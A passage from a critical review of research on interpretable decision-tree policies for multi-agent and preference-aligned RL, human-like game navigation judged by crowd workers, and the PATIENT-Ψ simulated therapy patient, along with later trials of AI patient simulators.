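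The researchers tested the trees in three simple simulated worlds. In *physical deception*, two defenders must cover two targets, and an adversary tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. In *cooperative navigation*, three agents must spread out over three targets without colliding. In *predator-prey*, two slow predators chase two faster prey. Besides IVIPER, the baselines were a tree trained on recordings of the expert and fitted Q-iteration, which uses a tree to estimate Q-values.

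The largest gain was in physical deception. With trees up to four tests deep, and averaged over five kinds of adversary, the defenders succeeded at these rates:

| Method | Defenders' success |
|---|---|
| MAVIPER | 77% |
| IVIPER | 33% |
| Tree trained on recordings | 24% |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 0.4% |

Milani and colleagues then looked at which features the trees used. MAVIPER's defenders usually each focused on a different target. IVIPER's defenders both focused mostly on the real target, which left the other target uncovered and could reveal to the adversary which one was real.

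MAVIPER also did best in cooperative navigation when the whole team used trees. In predator-prey, its lead over IVIPER was statistically significant in only two settings. But when the researchers used the environment's reward instead of success rates and replaced only one defender with a tree, the tree trained on recordings did best at a depth of six. They argue that this reward is misleading because it also depends on how well the adversary plays. This objection is reasonable and resembles the case against programmed rewards in BASALT.

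### Preferences about the tree itself

Two decision trees can earn the same reward while one is shorter or relies on a feature that the user considers important. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm called PASTEL to include such preferences in training.

PASTEL describes each tree with a few numbers, such as its reward, depth and number of leaves (the final actions at the ends of the branches), and assumes that a user's opinion of a tree is a weighted sum of these. It starts with a set of trees from VIPER and removes any that another tree beats or equals on every measure. It then shows the user two of the remaining trees, asks which is better, and uses the answer to update several estimates of the user's weights. For each estimate, an evolutionary algorithm creates new trees by swapping branches between good ones and making random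 changes. PASTEL picks its next question from the results.

The researchers simulated users instead of recruiting people, with 35 different sets of weights for each of two tasks, pole balancing and the pothole road. They scored the chosen tree from 0 to 1, where 1 is about the best the evolutionary algorithm could find if it knew the true weights. PASTEL scored 0.99 on pole balancing after 20 questions and 0.98 on the road after 40. It beat VIPER, which considers only reward, and a method that repeatedly compares the current favourite with a random challenger. Without breeding new trees, the scores fell to 0.89 and 0.94. Choosing the questions carefully made almost no difference compared with asking at random.

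These results show that PASTEL can recover preferences of the kind it assumes. They don't show that people's preferences about trees are of that kind. The test of noisy answers is also doubtful. The simulated users preferred tree A to tree B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

where u is the user's opinion of a tree. If A is better by 0.1, the user picks it 73% of the time when β is 10 and 99% of the time when β is 50. Milani and colleagues label β = 10 the easy setting and β = 50 the hard one, but by this formula the hard setting has the least noise.

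They justify using simulated users on ethical grounds, arguing that researchers should not burden people with studies that do little for the research goal. They also list the synthetic data as a limitation.

### When the input is an image

A tree is readable only if it tests something meaningful, unlike the brightness of a single pixel. VIPER's Pong tree used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) trained agents to work out such facts from images. One part of the network predicts concepts, such as whether a door is open, and another part chooses an action using only those concepts. An earlier method needed between 1 million and 15 million labelled concept examples for the five games tested, while LICORICE needed 300 to 5,000. It alternates between learning concepts and learning to act, skips near-identical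 frames, and collects labels where several copies of the concept model disagree. Its agents reached nearly 100% of the maximum reward in all five games, using labels from the games' own data, not from people. When GPT-4o supplied the labels instead, the agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two simple grid worlds but less than 25% in the other three games. The part that chooses the action is still a neural network, so a person can see which concepts it uses and test whether changing one changes the action, but cannot read the rule itself.

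### Can people understand the trees?

Topin et al. and *MAVIPER* both describe "sufficiently small" trees as interpretable, because a person can consider the whole policy at once. Neither paper tests how small a tree must be for a person to do this. Each extra level can double the number of branches, so a tree two tests deep has at most 4 final actions, one six deep (MAVIPER's limit) has at most 64, and one ten deep has at most 1,024.

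Depth is an imperfect guide, however. The trees for the pothole road were often nine or ten tests deep, but they could test only the car's position, so a person could rewrite one as a list of road sections with a lane for each. A tree of the same depth for predator-prey could draw on more than 20 features and would be much harder to follow. Kohler and colleagues also point out that the right measure depends on the purpose. The whole tree has to be small if someone wants to understand the whole policy, but only the path to an action has to be short to explain that one decision.

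Harder tasks tend to need either a larger tree or a sacrifice in performance:

| Task | Tree | Tree's result | Neural network's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing while moving right (VIPER) | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong (VIPER) | 31 nodes | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong (VIPER) | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot (VIPER) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
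| Physical deception, defenders' success (MAVIPER) | Up to 4 tests deep | 77% | 89% |
| Predator-prey, catches per game against expert prey (MAVIPER) | Up to 4 tests deep | 1.37 | 2.54 |

VIPER's half-cheetah tree earned only 4% less reward than the network, but its 9,757 nodes are too many for a person to keep in mind. MAVIPER's predators had trees that would fit on a page, but they made about half as many catches as the networks. Large trees can still be useful even when people can't understand them, because software can check them much faster than it can check a neural network.

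None of Milani's papers on CUSTARD, MAVIPER, PASTEL and LICORICE tested users' understanding. The last three came out after the survey recommended user studies, and *MAVIPER* cites the survey. The best evidence that the trees are readable is that researchers learned things from them, such as why IVIPER's defenders failed. But those researchers had built the systems and knew what to look for. A basic test would give people a tree and a situation they had not seen, ask them to predict the agent's action, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had only watched the agent play.

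## People as judges: human-like navigation and simulated patients

Milani's papers on decision trees did not include tests with users, but two of her other studies relied mainly on people's impressions. In one, crowd workers watched a video-game character and judged whether it moved like a person. In the other, therapists and students talked to a chatbot that played a patient and rated how realistic and useful it was. Impressions are a natural way to measure whether something looks human, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone has learned a skill from it.

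### Training an agent to move like a person

Game studios want believable computer-controlled characters, but scripting them by hand is slow, and agents trained by RL often move strangely. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) studied one basic behaviour, navigation. The team, which included researchers from Microsoft Research and the game studio Ninja Theory, used a 3D combat game stripped down to movement. The character starts on an island, jumps to the main map and runs to a goal in one of 16 places.

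Two of the three agents came from *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), which had already shown that an agent can reach the goal very well without looking human. Both were trained with the same reward, which gave them 1 point for reaching the goal and a little for getting closer, and subtracted 0.01 for every step and 1 for dying, for instance by falling off the map. At each step, they could do nothing, go forward, or turn 30, 45 or 90 degrees left or right. The *symbolic* agent received only a compact description of its situation, while the *hybrid* agent also received a small image.

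This reward has no term for style. Milani and colleagues watched the two agents and saw them swing the camera wildly, run into walls and sometimes move too slowly. They then trained a new version of the hybrid agent with a penalty for each fault, a technique called reward shaping, and let it turn in smaller increments, starting at 18 degrees. The penalty for hitting a wall was 0.05 points, the same as for five extra steps, or about a second of play. The agent could therefore score higher by taking a slightly longer route to avoid a wall.

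All three agents learned to reach the goal in about 12 seconds on average, so differences in skill can't explain why one looked more human than another.

Hand-written penalties work for walking, where the faults are easy to name. For fuzzy tasks such as building a house in BASALT, the researchers suggest learning from players' feedback instead.

### Could judges tell the difference?

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. Here the judges only watched videos. Each Mechanical Turk worker saw six pairs, each with one video of a person playing and one of an agent, and chose the player that moved more like a human would in the real world. The test assessed only human-likeness, which was one of many questions in BASALT. As in BASALT, the judges also gave written reasons.

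| Agent | Judges | Comparisons | Median accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 300 | 83% | 67–100% |
| Hybrid | 50 | 300 | 83% | 83–100% |
| Reward-shaping | 92 | 552 | 50% | 50–50% |

An agent passed if the confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Only the reward-shaping agent passed. The middle half of its judges got between two and four of the six pairs right, the same range that guessing would produce. The agent passed again in all 100 repeats of the analysis with random groups of 50 judges.

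The weak point is the small number of videos. Everyone judging a particular agent saw the same six pairs, so the interval reflects differences between judges but not between recordings. Judges shown six other clips might have recognized the agent. The researchers also changed the reward and the available turns together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more.

The judges reported the same median certainty about the symbolic and reward-shaping agents, even though they were usually right about the symbolic agent and no better than chance on the reward-shaping agent. Familiarity with video games did not predict accuracy for any of the agents.

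### What the judges looked for

*How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (2022), a short pilot by Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, had already examined the reasons judges wrote for their assessments of an agent that passed such a test. For the full study, two researchers labelled the cues in 395 responses about the hybrid and reward-shaping agents. Judges most often mentioned how smoothly the character moved, how it responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to have a goal. Smoothness made up about 40% of the cues for behaviour they considered human-like and 49% of the cues for behaviour they didn't consider human-like. Others mentioned collisions, compared the video with how they would play, or said their judgment was just a feeling.

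Judges disagreed about whether smooth movement suggested a human or a machine. Those who got at least five of the six pairs right were more likely to describe the human-like player as smooth, while less accurate judges were more likely to treat smoothness as a sign of a machine. Milani and colleagues suggest that the less accurate judges may have expected an AI to move perfectly. But most of these judges had probably watched the reward-shaping agent, which the researchers had trained to move smoothly, so they may have been describing a real difference in the videos. The overall mix of cues did not differ between the two agents, however, which is evidence against this second explanation.

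Some judges were also confused about the question, which asked about the real world. One objected that a real person would get hurt jumping down so far. Another thought a brief bump into a wall looked human, because players get distracted and look away from the screen. Of the 53 responses the researchers checked, 11 were clearly about how people play games, only two were clearly about how people move in real life, and 40 were unclear. Milani and colleagues suspect that their earlier questions about gaming experience caused the confusion. The instructions probably contributed too, since they told judges to assume the human was "a competent player".

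The right question to ask judges depends on what the agent is for. An agent that tests new games in place of players should look as if a person is controlling it, including when it bumps into things. A character meant to make the game world feel real should move as a person would in that world. The study aimed for realistic movement, but many of its judges may have been assessing whether the agent looked like it was controlled by a player.

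A judge who could block the agent's path might find it easier than one watching a video to recognize that the agent isn't human. The researchers accept this, but note that in earlier in-game tests, some players concentrated on playing and neglected the judging.

### A patient built from beliefs

Trainee therapists often practise by role-playing with classmates. For *Patient-Ψ*, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve therapists, social workers and students about this. All seven experts in the group said their training had not prepared them for real patients, who were much messier than the examples in manuals. Milani, joint first author with Ruiyi Wang, worked on these interviews and the later user study.

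The team's answer was PATIENT-Ψ, a chatbot for practising cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In CBT, a therapist helps a patient to notice and change the thoughts and beliefs that keep their distress going. To do this, the therapist has to work out the patient's cognitive model, a map of how beliefs lead to thoughts, feelings and actions. Each simulated patient has a map with eight parts. Here is one for an invented patient, Daniel:

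| Part | Daniel |
|---|---|
| Relevant history | His father mocked his mistakes at school |
| Core belief | I am incompetent |
| Intermediate belief | If I ask for help, people will find out |
| Coping strategy | Works late and hides problems |
| Situation | His manager returns a report with comments |
| Automatic thought | She has realised I can't do this |
| Emotions | Anxious, ashamed |
| Behaviour | Rewrites the whole report overnight |

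Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 such maps, drawing on summaries of therapy transcripts. GPT-4 plays the patient. Its prompt contains the map and instructions to speak naturally, reveal deeper concerns gradually and never mention the map directly. The prompt also sets one of six conversational styles based on the interviews: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, prone to tangents, or too eager to please.

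Suppose a trainee picks the reserved style and gets Daniel. The trainee reads his history and asks about his week. Daniel says it was busy and he had to redo a report. The trainee asks what went through his mind when the report came back, and he says, "I don't know. I suppose she'd noticed." If the trainee asks what she had noticed, Daniel admits that he has never felt able to do the job, but if the trainee moves on to his sleep, that belief may stay hidden.

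While talking with Daniel, the trainee fills in a blank map and writes "I am a failure" as the core belief. The program then shows the original map, with "I am incompetent", next to the trainee's version, and the trainee can go back and ask Daniel more questions. This doesn't require a supervisor, but the comparison only shows what the trainee missed, not which question would have uncovered it.

None of the 106 simulated patients has the belief "I don't deserve to live", although it is on the textbook list that the psychologists used.

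### What the experts and trainees thought

Twenty experts and 13 trainees each held two sessions with PATIENT-Ψ and two with a plain GPT-4 patient, in random order. The instructions for the plain version specified only a patient with problems such as depression and anxiety. Participants then compared the two with each other and with traditional training, such as role-play with classmates. In the table, 2 means the first option is much better and −2 means the second is much better.

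| Comparison | Realism (experts) | Improving skills (experts) | Improving skills (trainees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATIENT-Ψ vs plain GPT-4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| PATIENT-Ψ vs traditional training | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Plain GPT-4 vs traditional training | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Experts complained that plain GPT-4 gave away too much. One said it was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist".

The detailed realism ratings give less support to the central idea. PATIENT-Ψ's lead over plain GPT-4 was 1.3 for conversational style and 1.1 for emotional states, but only 0.6 for unhealthy patterns of thought, which the map is supposed to supply. Much of the realism may have come from the instructions about how to talk. The skills ratings can't separate the effects of the map and the styles either, because plain GPT-4 had no choice of styles and no map to show at the end. Participants could probably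 also tell which system was the new one, and the team recruited them through its professional contacts and their referrals.

The feedback is only useful if the simulated patient behaves according to its map. Experts rated how well the patients did this at 4.0 out of 5 overall. One expert wanted patients to name their emotions more, which would make the map easier to recover. Another, who works with people from prisons, said those people tend not to use feeling words at all, so a patient who did would be less realistic.

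Experts also had trouble identifying the exact beliefs. On the textbook's list of 19 core beliefs, their choices matched the maps with an F1 score of 0.44, where 1 is perfect and both missed and wrong choices lower the score. They scored 0.77 when only the three broad groups (helpless, unlovable and worthless) counted. "I am a failure" and "I am incompetent" both belong to the helpless group, so Daniel's trainee may have done about as well as an expert would.

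Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the human judges. GPT-4 and Llama 3 read the experts' conversations and rated how realistic the patients were. They gave PATIENT-Ψ 3.53 and 3.06 out of 5, respectively, compared with 4.10 from the experts. Both also rated plain GPT-4 higher than PATIENT-Ψ, reversing the experts' ranking. GPT-4 did better at matching conversations to maps. Given five options for one part of a map, it picked the right one 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the part. However, the wrong options were taken at random from other patients and were probably easy to rule out. These were 2024 models, and current ones may be better judges of realism. The result is still a reason to compare a model's ratings with those of people who know real patients before using it to check a simulation.

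### Does practice improve real skills?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only perceived improvement, after two sessions, in a small sample. They call for randomised trials that measure skill over time. Several such trials of other simulated patients have since appeared, with mixed results.

People feel more capable after many kinds of training, which is one reason for caution. Cecil, Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes and insecurities*, randomly assigned 87 psychology students and trainee therapists to four sessions with an AI patient or four role-play videos. Self-rated competence and confidence rose in both groups, and the gains were not significantly larger with the AI patient. Neither group improved significantly on a test of knowledge about mental disorders. The study could have missed a small difference,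 but it suggests that a rise in confidence is weak evidence of the value of talking to a simulated patient.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 94 novice counsellors practise with AI patients and gave half of them AI feedback on each reply. Those without feedback became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings, even though the share of their replies showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points. Those with feedback asked better questions and reflected more of what the patient had said, and their empathy did not fall. Software scored the replies and made a fair number of mistakes, but the gap in empathy between the groups was large, at 15 points.

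Louie and colleagues convincingly attribute this to how their simulated patients reacted. The patients pushed back against advice, so both groups gave bad advice less often. But the patients reacted similarly to replies with and without empathy, so novices without feedback had no reason to keep trying to be empathetic. Between 88 and 92 of the 94 novices still rated each patient as authentic, which shows that a patient can seem realistic without responding to a skill that trainees need to practise.

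In *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested a virtual cancer patient that users rated only 3.4 out of 5 for realism. For half an hour, 51 clinicians and students either practised with this patient and received feedback or read about the same skills. Everyone spoke to a human actor before and after, and raters who did not know which training each person had received scored the conversations. Scores rose from 0.52 to 0.67 with the virtual patient and from 0.59 to 0.65 with reading. These scores are better evidence than self-reports because they measure skill with a human being. But the two groups finished almost level, so part of the virtual patient group's larger gain may reflect its lower starting score. The second conversation also took place the same day, so the study doesn't show whether the gains last.

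The longest trial found no clear benefit. Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, followed 50 medical students for a year and gave 22 of them an AI patient for the last three months, on top of their normal course. Those 22 students' scores in the usual practical exam rose somewhat more than the others', but the difference was not statistically significant. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit, and 13 of the 50 students did not complete all the study's requirements. The paper also cites a larger trial by Tyrrell and colleagues, with 378 students, in which AI patients did worse than human actors.

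None of these trials used PATIENT-Ψ, and none measured how well trainees work out a patient's beliefs, which is the skill it was built to teach. PATIENT-Ψ also gives a different kind of feedback from the one that helped in the counselling study. It shows trainees the right answer at the end, whereas Louie and colleagues' system told novices what was wrong with a particular reply and suggested a better one.
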